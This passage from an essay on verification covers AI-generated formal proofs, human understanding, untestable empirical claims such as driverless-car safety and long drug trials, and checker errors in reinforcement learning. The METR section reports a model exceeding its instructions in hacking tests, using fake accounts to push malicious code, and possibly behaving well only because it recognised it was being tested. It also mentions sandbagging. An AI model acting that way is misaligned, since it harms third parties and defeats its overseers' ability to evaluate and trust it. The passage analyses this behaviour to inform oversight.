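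The Navier–Stokes mismatches are unrelated to this limit. Bastounis and colleagues found them by asking GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies and then checking the two proofs by hand. The model took less than four minutes on each proof, while the manual checking was slow and delicate. So AI systems can already help find unfaithful translations, even though no system can be guaranteed to find them all.

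### How quickly the gap is closing

Progress in 2026 was very fast. In 2025, formalizing global class field theory seemed like a fantasy to Buzzard. Sol took three weeks to write a 1.2-million-line proof of the missing theorem for the Erdős counterexample. Mathlib had about 2.3 million lines at the time, after nine years of work.

A slightly earlier project by Meta shows how much the library mattered then. In May 2026 the company claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues describe how members of the Lean community quickly found serious errors. One member, Brian Nugent, looked at the code for a book on algebraic geometry and found that it proved the results already in Mathlib, about 60% of the book, and failed on all the others. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems.

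By the autumn, AI systems could build much of the missing material themselves. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic cut the time for formalizing Fermat's last theorem from 11 days to 30 hours by November 9. Within about a week, Axiom announced formalizations of four bodies of work:

- the classification of finite simple groups
- the Stacks Project, a huge open-source textbook on algebraic geometry
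- the Weil conjectures, a set of celebrated theorems that link geometry and number theory
- the first seven chapters of a textbook on cluster algebras

A long-awaited formal proof of another result, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, appeared on November 10. Harald Helfgott had claimed to prove this in 2013, but his argument had problems that needed fixing and eventually ran to more than 500 pages.

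These projects fill the gap unevenly. Many famous problems in number theory and combinatorics take only a few lines to state, so a missing library mostly affects their proofs. In algebraic geometry and finite group theory, the statements themselves may need thousands of lines of definitions. An AI system can write those definitions too, but people then have to decide whether they are right. A formalization may also cover only what one theorem needs, as with the special cases in Anthropic's Fermat proof, so the next project has to start again.

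Benchmarks can hide this unevenness. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* ranks AI systems by how many hard problems they formalize. The leading system had solved 45 problems in one version and 264 in another. But the benchmark accepts only problems that can be stated using Mathlib's existing definitions and perhaps a page of additions, which would exclude the Hodge conjecture. A high score therefore does not show that a system can write 10,000 lines of correct definitions.

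### Should a library need human reviewers?

Mathlib's maintainers rely on expert review, which makes the library trustworthy but slow to grow. Lean Pool, an AI-generated library that builds on Tau Ceti, collects formalizations outside Mathlib's scope. It replaces human review with fixed automatic checks and language-model review. Its developers accept a lower standard of review so that the library can grow faster.

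If a formal library defines a concept incorrectly, proofs that use the concept will still compile and their theorems will still be true as formal statements, but the theorems won't mean what their names suggest. Bastounis and colleagues warn that even one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could undermine the results that depend on it. Their evidence from Meta's textbooks suggests that AI reviewers could not be relied on to catch such mistakes, at least in May 2026.

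Human reviewers can't keep up with AI systems that write a million lines of code in three weeks. Sol's class field theory code proved hard theorems that no human team had finished formalizing. Buzzard, who helps maintain Mathlib, called some of it horrible but concluded that large AI-generated developments of mathematics are inevitable.

Definitions and proofs need different kinds of review. The kernel checks an ugly proof as strictly as an elegant one, so nobody has to read a proof to certify it. Mathlib's reviewers also want code that other people can understand and reuse, but that is a separate goal. Definitions, however, need a reader who knows the subject. In the classification, definitions make up roughly 2% of the code behind the statement (about 5,600 of more than 250,000 lines). Experts could realistically review that much, and once they approve a definition, every later theorem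 can use it.

Formal Conjectures already puts most of its effort into statements. Contributors write conjectures in Lean without proofs, reviewers check them carefully, and the project plans to run DeepMind's prover AlphaProof periodically to look for mistakes. This can help because a misstated conjecture is often much easier to prove or disprove than the real one. For example, if AlphaProof disproved a famous conjecture in a few seconds by setting every variable to 0, reviewers would know to check whether the Lean statement should have excluded that case.

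## Is a result checked if only a machine can follow it?

A machine check can establish that a theorem is true, but a reader may also want to know why it is true and whether it was the theorem anybody needed. People who worked through a proof themselves usually learned something about all three. AI systems now produce proofs that establish only that the theorem is true.

As an example of what understanding adds, Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that he can reject the claim that 131 times 137 is four million without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. In his view, understanding a result means making it fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. By that standard, nobody understood the Riemann hypothesis when the Lean community certified it. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," he said, as quoted in McBurnett's *After the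 heroes* (2026).

### People as checkers

Mathematicians who read proofs are also checkers, but they are not perfectly sound, as the faulty 1986 proof in the classification showed. They are also becoming less complete as checkers, because the number of correct proofs is growing much faster than the time people have to read them. At ten pages a day, a person would need 68 years to read the 250,000-page prose version of Alpöge's proof.

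Much shorter proofs also go unread. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the Fields Medalist Terence Tao describes a public database of Erdős's problems that holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to check them, and some of the people who submitted them admit that they aren't qualified to check them. Authors may also stop arranging tedious calculations so that a person can verify them. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that they will increasingly hand these calculations over to software.

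A readable proof is not necessarily a better one. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was correct but that nobody could read, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that another mathematician had been reading Masullo's draft for months. About eight hours after it went online, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems. McBurnett recounts that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean and found that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, which left the hard part unproved.

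People may be able to follow the machine's proof if somebody rewrites it, and several mathematicians began doing so within days. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, dated November 22, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright. Jimmie Adriazola's 73-page account, written with Claude, also lists the steps it assumes without proof. Readers of either can follow part of the argument but still depend on Lean for the rest.

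### Is a computer proof an experiment?

Philosophers debated a version of this question after Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that they can read and check it themselves. Nobody could do this for the computer's part of the proof. People believed that part because they had found computers to be reliable, much as physicists trust an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must also accept that mathematical knowledge can rest partly on empirical evidence.

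Tymoczko told a story about Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He argued that relying on a computer has the same logical form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied that surveyability affects whether we can check a proof, not whether it is one. On this view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way of checking without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations by people, whose accuracy we also know from experience. As a compromise, Edward Swart proposed a category halfway between conjecture and theorem in 1980, as Big Think recounts. Other contributors drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, in which a correct calculation, unlike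 an experiment, could not have turned out differently. Secco and Pereira (2017) examine the role of this distinction in the debate.

The computer proof of the four-color theorem does depend on experience, as Tymoczko argued, but his critics were right that this was nothing new in kind, because every proof too long to keep in one's head depends on experience too. Gonthier's formal proof later reduced this dependence to trust in Coq and the machine running it.

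Gonthier's formalization made people surer of an existing proof but did little to explain the theorem. Robin Thomas and three other mathematicians had written that proof, which was simpler than the original. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), Thomas described the theorem as "not yet fully understood", more than twenty years after it was first proved.

### Must somebody at the end of the chain understand?

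John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that most of what anyone knows depends on other people. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, so each had to trust that the others had good reasons for their parts. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

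Mathematicians depend on each other in the same way. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind observes that they routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. Nguyen sees no difference in principle when the theorem comes from a machine and has a formal proof.

In Hardwig's example, somebody understood each piece of the evidence, but when the Lean community certified the Riemann hypothesis, the chain of trust ended in programs. De Toffoli and Duede think this difference matters. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026), they argue that mathematicians value proofs because a reader can, in principle, check a proof alone and so have a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. A proof can do this only if people can understand and share it, so they doubt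 that formal proofs should be the ideal. In *Proofs for a Price* (2024), De Toffoli had emphasised how easily people make mistakes when checking proofs, and suggested that proof assistants could help. The two positions are compatible, because a machine can be the more reliable checker without giving anyone insight.

Benjamin Friedman of the Université du Québec à Montréal makes a related complaint in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". He describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, and Lean as a mechanical sceptic. When Lean accepts a proof, nobody's mental picture becomes clearer, whereas a human sceptic learns from the exchange. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why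 it can't.

That fairly describes what the reader misses, but "authority" is a misleading account of why people believe the result. Anyone with enough computer memory can rerun a kernel or write a new one, which isn't possible with an expert's judgement. The agreement of several independent kernels on the Riemann hypothesis is more like a measurement that several laboratories have repeated. Friedman's standard for knowledge is also so strict that most mathematicians don't meet it even for Fermat's last theorem. He doesn't consider himself to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

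### How far have people digested a result?

In his essay, Tao divides understanding into stages. Somebody generates a proof, and then somebody verifies it. Next, somebody explains it clearly, and other mathematicians digest the result, meaning that they absorb it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result enters the textbooks, often with a better proof than the original. AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages. Tao expects a backlog at the later ones, which he calls "proof indigestion", and thinks AI can speed up textbook writing the least.

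On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were. Two are about fluids with no outside force acting on them.

| Result | Lean proof | Written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Flows without friction can break down in finite time (Euler equations) | Yes | Readable by people |
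| Flows with friction can too (Navier–Stokes equations) | Yes | Strategy broadly clear, but still needs a proper write-up |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Yes | None |

All three had the same kind of machine certificate, but people understood them to very different degrees.

Tao also concludes from this that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". The Lean and Mathlib communities, by contrast, certified the proof and wrote that they looked forward to others explaining its new ideas. Tao and the communities both treat verification as a separate stage that comes before explanation, but they differ over whether a result should be released before anyone can explain it.

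Early publication has clearly had benefits. Within ten days of the release, other people had shortened the proof and mapped its structure, and Axiom had extended the method to a wider class of problems, assuming three published theorems are true. None of them could have started if Alpöge had waited until he could give the talk.

### Which objections are about truth?

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which describes solving problems as only a proxy for understanding. They write that in the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which others then spent years discussing and simplifying. They fear that companies racing to produce answers will break the connection between solving problems and finding new ideas.

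Other mathematicians share the concern but only part of the analysis. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems to gain understanding. He does not want to call either attitude the right one. Levent Doğan, who wrote the second Proofs and Prompts response, agrees that understanding is the goal, but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

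We can sort these claims by whether accepting them should change how confident we are in the theorem. The medallists' declaration and Gowers's reply shouldn't, because both are about what mathematics is for. Tao's rule is about what to publish. Friedman's complaint is about what one person can claim to know, and he believes the verified results anyway. De Toffoli and Duede mostly argue about what deserves to be called a proof. Their one claim that bears on truth is that formal proofs are "no panacea for error". That is correct in general, as the kernel bugs of July 2026 showed, but the Riemann proof has passed so many independent checks that there is little room to doubt it.

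The result is checked in the sense that we have excellent evidence that it is true. The people who object are mostly asking for something other than evidence that it is true, and what they want also has practical uses.

### What an overseer loses

An overseer who understands a result has a second, independent way to catch mistakes. Buzzard's remark about odd numbers is a small example, since it lets a reader spot a wrong answer without repeating the calculation. An overseer who understands a correct proof can also notice that it proves the wrong statement. For example, anyone who had followed the proof of the altered Goldbach conjecture would have wondered how 3 and 3 could add up to 20.

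Sometimes the formal statement is exactly the one people asked for, but another question matters more. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities:

- Smooth flows stay smooth forever.
- Some flows break down, but the equations still determine what happens next.
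- Some flows break down, and afterwards the equations allow more than one future.

A proof of breakdown excludes only the first. The mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya instead emphasized whether the equations determine a single future. That question may matter more to someone who wants to use the equations for prediction. A theorem about breakdown does not settle it by itself, and checking the proof with a kernel cannot reveal that limitation.

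For now, people have to notice such things. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) in June that the models were weak at understanding why anyone was working on a problem and had no broader agenda of their own. Models have improved a lot since then, so this may not last. But an overseer who lets an AI system both choose and answer the questions needs some other way to tell whether the questions are the right ones.

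The more completely the formal statement captures what the overseer wants, the less it matters that only a machine can follow the proof. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) gives program verification as an area where people want formal guarantees even without an intuitive proof. An overseer who only wants a new chip design to always give the same outputs as the old one has little reason to read a proof that it does. But if an AI system proves only that its sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, the program could meet that requirement by always returning an empty list. In that case, an overseer who asked where the proof uses the original list would learn that it never does.

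## Which true empirical claims cannot be tested in time?

Whether a drug saves lives or a car is safe depends on facts that somebody has to observe, and sometimes nobody can observe them before people need the answer. A sorting program doesn't have this problem, because its behaviour follows from its code and a proof can cover everything it will ever do. Five obstacles account for most cases where the observations can't be made in time, and extra money helps with some more than others.

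| Obstacle | Example of a claim | Would more money speed up the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | This flight software fails less than once in a billion hours | Yes, by running many copies at once, but rarely by enough |
| Long horizons | Ten years of this drug prevents more deaths than five | Hardly |
| Counterfactuals | This passenger would have been hurt with a human driver | No |
| Harmful or destructive tests | This fuse will blow when it should | Only by testing other fuses |
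| Rival theories that predict the same data | This AI model behaves well because of its training, not because it knows it is being watched | Only if someone finds a case where the predictions differ |

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

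(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 clean trials give an upper bound of about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher, all 300 trials would be clean less than 5% of the time.

A common target for life-critical aircraft systems is less than one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, establishing this takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years of running one unit or 340 years of running a thousand at once.

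Even with unlimited time, this test would leave many true reliability claims uncertified. A system that averages one failure per billion hours has only a 5% chance of running for 3 billion hours without one. A system that fails a tenth as often still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in that time.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

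They then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

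The second shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers can realistically measure a rate of one in a million, but the much smaller figure depends on the assumption of independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take about as long as testing the whole system.

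A system that receives few inputs can be tested in time, because the test has to cover a number of inputs rather than a number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so it doesn't have this advantage. For such systems, Butler and Finelli saw only two options, accepting a lower target or no longer trying to establish reliability by experiment, and found neither appealing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

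### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

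Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. An estimate based on *x* deaths has a margin of error of about 1.96/√*x*, as a share of the estimate. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety until a great many of them are on the road.

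By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's test requires. But the test allows no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the death counts because the human death rate includes such cases. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

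Waymo compares its record with that of human drivers in the same areas:

| Claim | Can the mileage settle it? |
|---|---|
| Waymo has fewer crashes that injure someone | Yes: about 180, against an expected 1,020 |
| It has fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone | Yes: about 3, against an expected 58 |
| It has fewer fatal crashes | No: Waymo itself considers the mileage too small |
| It is safer on freeways or in snow | No: the comparison covers only surface streets, in places with little snow |
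| The latest software is as safe as earlier versions | No: the figures pool all releases |

The first two results are strong because injuries are much more common than deaths and the differences are large. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the government, and it publishes the data so others can check the analysis.

The last row matters for any system that changes often. Strictly speaking, each new release starts again at zero miles, and the old miles count only as far as the new software resembles the old. Waymo therefore approves releases by other means, such as simulation, and later uses the crash record to check that its approval process works.

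Kalra and Paddock's calculation also leaves out what engineers know about a car before it is driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher objected that nobody would build a self-driving car without good reasons to think it safe. Suppose a car is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who began with a 10% suspicion that it was dangerous should lower that to about 1.4%, while someone who began at 50% should lower it to about 11%. The confidence those miles justify therefore depends on how safe the car seemed beforehand. The researcher warned that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this more realistic method, which takes prior knowledge into account.

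### What would have happened otherwise

Waymo (2026) also announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries they would otherwise have suffered. Nobody can identify these people, and the figure comes from subtracting Waymo's injury crashes from the number expected of human drivers, so it depends on how accurately the company estimated that number.

For example, the police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without this correction, the expected number would be closer to 700, and the 841 would fall to about 510. The correction matters much more to the count of people spared than to the claim that Waymo's cars are safer, because their crash rate would still be more than 70% lower without it.

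A randomized experiment could improve the estimate, but some counterfactual claims would remain untestable even with unlimited data. Suppose that in a very large drug trial 60% of treated patients recover, compared with 40% of untreated ones. The drug may have cured 20% of patients and harmed nobody, or it may have cured 60% and harmed the other 40%, who would have recovered without it. Both possibilities produce the same results, because the trial never observes the same patient both with and without the drug. So even if the drug harms nobody, the trial could not certify that.

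### Waiting for the outcome

Tamoxifen is a drug women take after breast cancer to keep it from returning. Between 1996 and 2005, the ATLAS trial enrolled 12,894 women who had already taken it for about five years, and randomly assigned half of them to continue for another five. During those extra years, breast cancer deaths among women with oestrogen-sensitive tumours were only about 3% lower in the group that continued than in the group that stopped. After that, they were 29% lower. The researchers published these results in 2012.

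If ten years of tamoxifen was better than five, that was already true in 1996, but no trial could have shown it then. Enrolling more women would only have given a more precise estimate for the early years, when there was little benefit to find. A larger trial can't replace a longer one here because the effect takes ten years to appear, whereas the rate of a rare event can be estimated by observing a thousand units for one year instead of one unit for a thousand years. Doctors and regulators often have to act before such a trial is complete.

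A claim may also never be tested because people reject it first. If an AI system recommends a treatment that doctors consider wrong, they will not give it, so the patient never has the outcome that would show the advice was good. Manheim's example of a cancer that no human can see on the scan is different, because a tumour that doctors can diagnose may appear a year later and would show that the system was right, if anyone went back to check. Forecasts for 2050 can also be checked eventually, and anyone can check today whether a forecaster's answers contradict each other.

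### Tests that destroy or harm

The only sure way to find out whether a fuse will blow is to blow it, which destroys it. A manufacturer can test a random sample of 300 and, if all of them work, conclude from the rule of three that at most about 1% of the batch is faulty. This certifies the batch, but the remaining fuses are still individually untested.

Some tests are possible but would be wrong to carry out. By the 1950s several studies had found far more lung cancer among smokers than nonsmokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, which would produce the same pattern as smoking causing cancer. A trial could have shown whether smoking was the cause, but researchers would have had to make thousands of people smoke for decades.

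In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues found a way to distinguish between the two explanations without a trial. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Cornfield showed that for a hidden trait to explain the whole difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of any such trait. The argument did not rule out Fisher's theory, but it made the theory look implausible by specifying what it required.

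### When AI ideas outrun experiments

AI systems can now propose hypotheses far faster than laboratories can test them. If a system suggests a thousand drug targets in an afternoon and a laboratory can test fifty a year, testing them all will take twenty years. Many of the correct suggestions will wait most of that time to be certified.

Few studies have measured how many AI-generated findings are accurate. *Kosmos*, by Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues (2025), describes an AI system that reads papers and analyses data for up to 12 hours. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from the system's reports. They judged 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis to be accurate, compared with 82.1% of those based on published literature and 57.9% of those that combined the evidence into an interpretation. New scientific ideas usually appear in interpretations, which are also the hardest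 statements to check because nobody can simply rerun the code or look up the source.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for running the experiment. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out randomly assigned research ideas about language models, some from an AI system and some from human experts. Reviewers had rated the AI system's ideas higher before the experiments were run. Once they saw the results, they lowered their ratings of those ideas more than their ratings of the human ones, and the AI system's lead disappeared.

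Success rates in drug development drop similarly as the claims get more demanding. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted the AI-discovered drug candidates that had finished early trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that completed Phase I, which mainly tests whether a drug is safe to take, 21 succeeded. Only 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase II, which tests whether it works. Ten trials are too few for a reliable percentage, and all three studies used systems much weaker than those of late 2026. Better models should produce better hypotheses, but researchers will still have to wait as long to see how patients respond.

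*Recursive Oversight Decomposition* proposes breaking a scientific claim into pieces of evidence that people can validate separately. Its abstract proposes experiments but reports no results. The method may usefully expose hidden assumptions, but if one of the pieces is a ten-year trial, validating the claim still requires running that trial.

### Why METR agreed with a claim it considered unproven

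Nearly all of these obstacles apply to the empirical claim "This AI model will not cause a catastrophe." The event would be rare, a direct test would be unacceptable, and good behaviour in safer tests has more than one explanation.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic supports this by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if it were wrong about the models.

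METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

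The two judgements fit together because a model can be safe in two ways. It may be unable to cause a catastrophe, or it may be able to but not do it. Evaluators can gather evidence of inability by giving the model hard tasks and seeing whether it fails, although it could fail on purpose. They can't directly test whether a capable model would cause a catastrophe, because nobody can safely create the situation in which it could. As models become more capable, the evidence of inability disappears, and the argument for safety has to depend on how the model would behave. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

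By the rule of three, a model that behaves well in 3,000 independent test scenarios could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as one in 1,000. In a million such situations a day, that would mean up to 1,000 incidents. Even this bound assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts how its model Mythos 5 behaved when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested its hacking skills. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models realized they were being tested, according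 to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Both explanations predict good behaviour whenever a model suspects a test. Their predictions differ only when the model believes that nobody is watching, which is hard to arrange if the model is good at recognizing tests. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that future experiments will therefore reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave if truly unconstrained. That conclusion seems too strong, since researchers may find ways to hide a test or to study a model's internal workings. But the difficulty does explain why passing more tests might not show which explanation is correct.

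Anthropic combines four kinds of evidence against unknown, pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the actual training process, and an alignment assessment. The experiments and the examination of training support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason, an assumption that failed for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. A model that recognized when it was being tested could undermine both the alignment assessment and the apparently good record of earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

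The October review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had much more access for a second review, of the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Access is especially useful for checking claims about the speed of research, because outsiders can examine records of past work. Records of good behaviour are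 less informative about what a model would do in a new situation.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge how well the evidence supports a claim of "low risk", although the claim would still not be certified.

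### Can a theory earn belief without a test?

Physicists have argued about a more extreme case. String theory describes elementary particles as vibrations of tiny strings, whose direct effects would probably appear only at energies around a million billion times higher than any particle accelerator has reached. Many physicists nevertheless have considerable confidence in it. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid defended that confidence with three arguments, which he called non-empirical confirmation:

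- Physicists have searched hard for alternatives that do the same job and have found none.
- Earlier theories with this kind of support later passed their tests. The Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and found in 2012, is the main example.
- The theory turned out to explain things that nobody designed it to explain.

George Ellis and Joe Silk argued in *Nature* in December 2014 that defenders of an untested theory should say what observation would persuade them to abandon it, and that a theory is not scientific if there is no such observation. They cited supersymmetry, which predicts a partner for every known particle. When experiments failed to find these partners, supporters could adjust the theory to make the partners too heavy to have been detected. Ellis and Silk feared that relaxing the demand for tests would damage public trust in science.

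Part of the disagreement is about the word "confirmation". Dawid used it in the statistical sense, in which evidence confirms a theory if it makes the theory more probable. Many physicists call a theory confirmed when they can treat it as established. The physicist Carlo Rovelli later objected that Dawid's usage blurs this difference.

Dawid's first argument can work in the statistical sense. Suppose there is a 50% chance that only one theory fits everything we know, in which case ours is true, and a 50% chance that ten equally plausible theories fit, including ours. Our theory then starts with a 55% probability of being true. If physicists search for alternatives and find none, that probability rises to 85% if the search would miss all existing alternatives only 20% of the time, but only to about 57% if it would miss them 90% of the time.

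So the argument depends on how well physicists have searched for alternatives to string theory, and nobody knows how good they are at finding them. The discovery of the Higgs boson suggests that we can trust their judgement, though cautiously, since supersymmetric particles have not been found. Dawid's arguments can justify working on an untested theory and giving it some credence, but I think Ellis and Silk are right that such arguments can't replace a test. AI systems could search for alternatives much more widely than people have, and finding a good one would weaken the case for string theory without any new experiment.

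## How often do working checkers reject correct answers, and what does that do to training?

Widely used checkers for mathematics reject about one correct answer in seven, and on science questions they can reject more than half. Unlike most of the correct outputs discussed so far, for which no checker could return a verdict, these go uncertified because a checker returns the wrong one. If the checker is also used to train a model, its mistakes affect the model's later answers.

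### How verdicts become training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, say eight. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes attempts with rewards above the average for those eight more likely, and attempts with rewards below it less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

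Let *a* be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and *r* the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 − *r* on average, and a wrong answer earns *a*. The gap between them is

*J* = (1 − *r*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *r*

If *a* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.30, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.05, so *J* = 0.65. A perfect checker has a *J* of 1, and one that accepts or rejects by coin flip has a *J* of 0.

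Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed an idealized version of this training in which the checker makes random errors. If *J* is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and a smaller *J* only slows this. If *J* is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. They tested the prediction by training a small model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping some of the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 13% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

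| False acceptance rate *a* | False rejection rate *r* | *J* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

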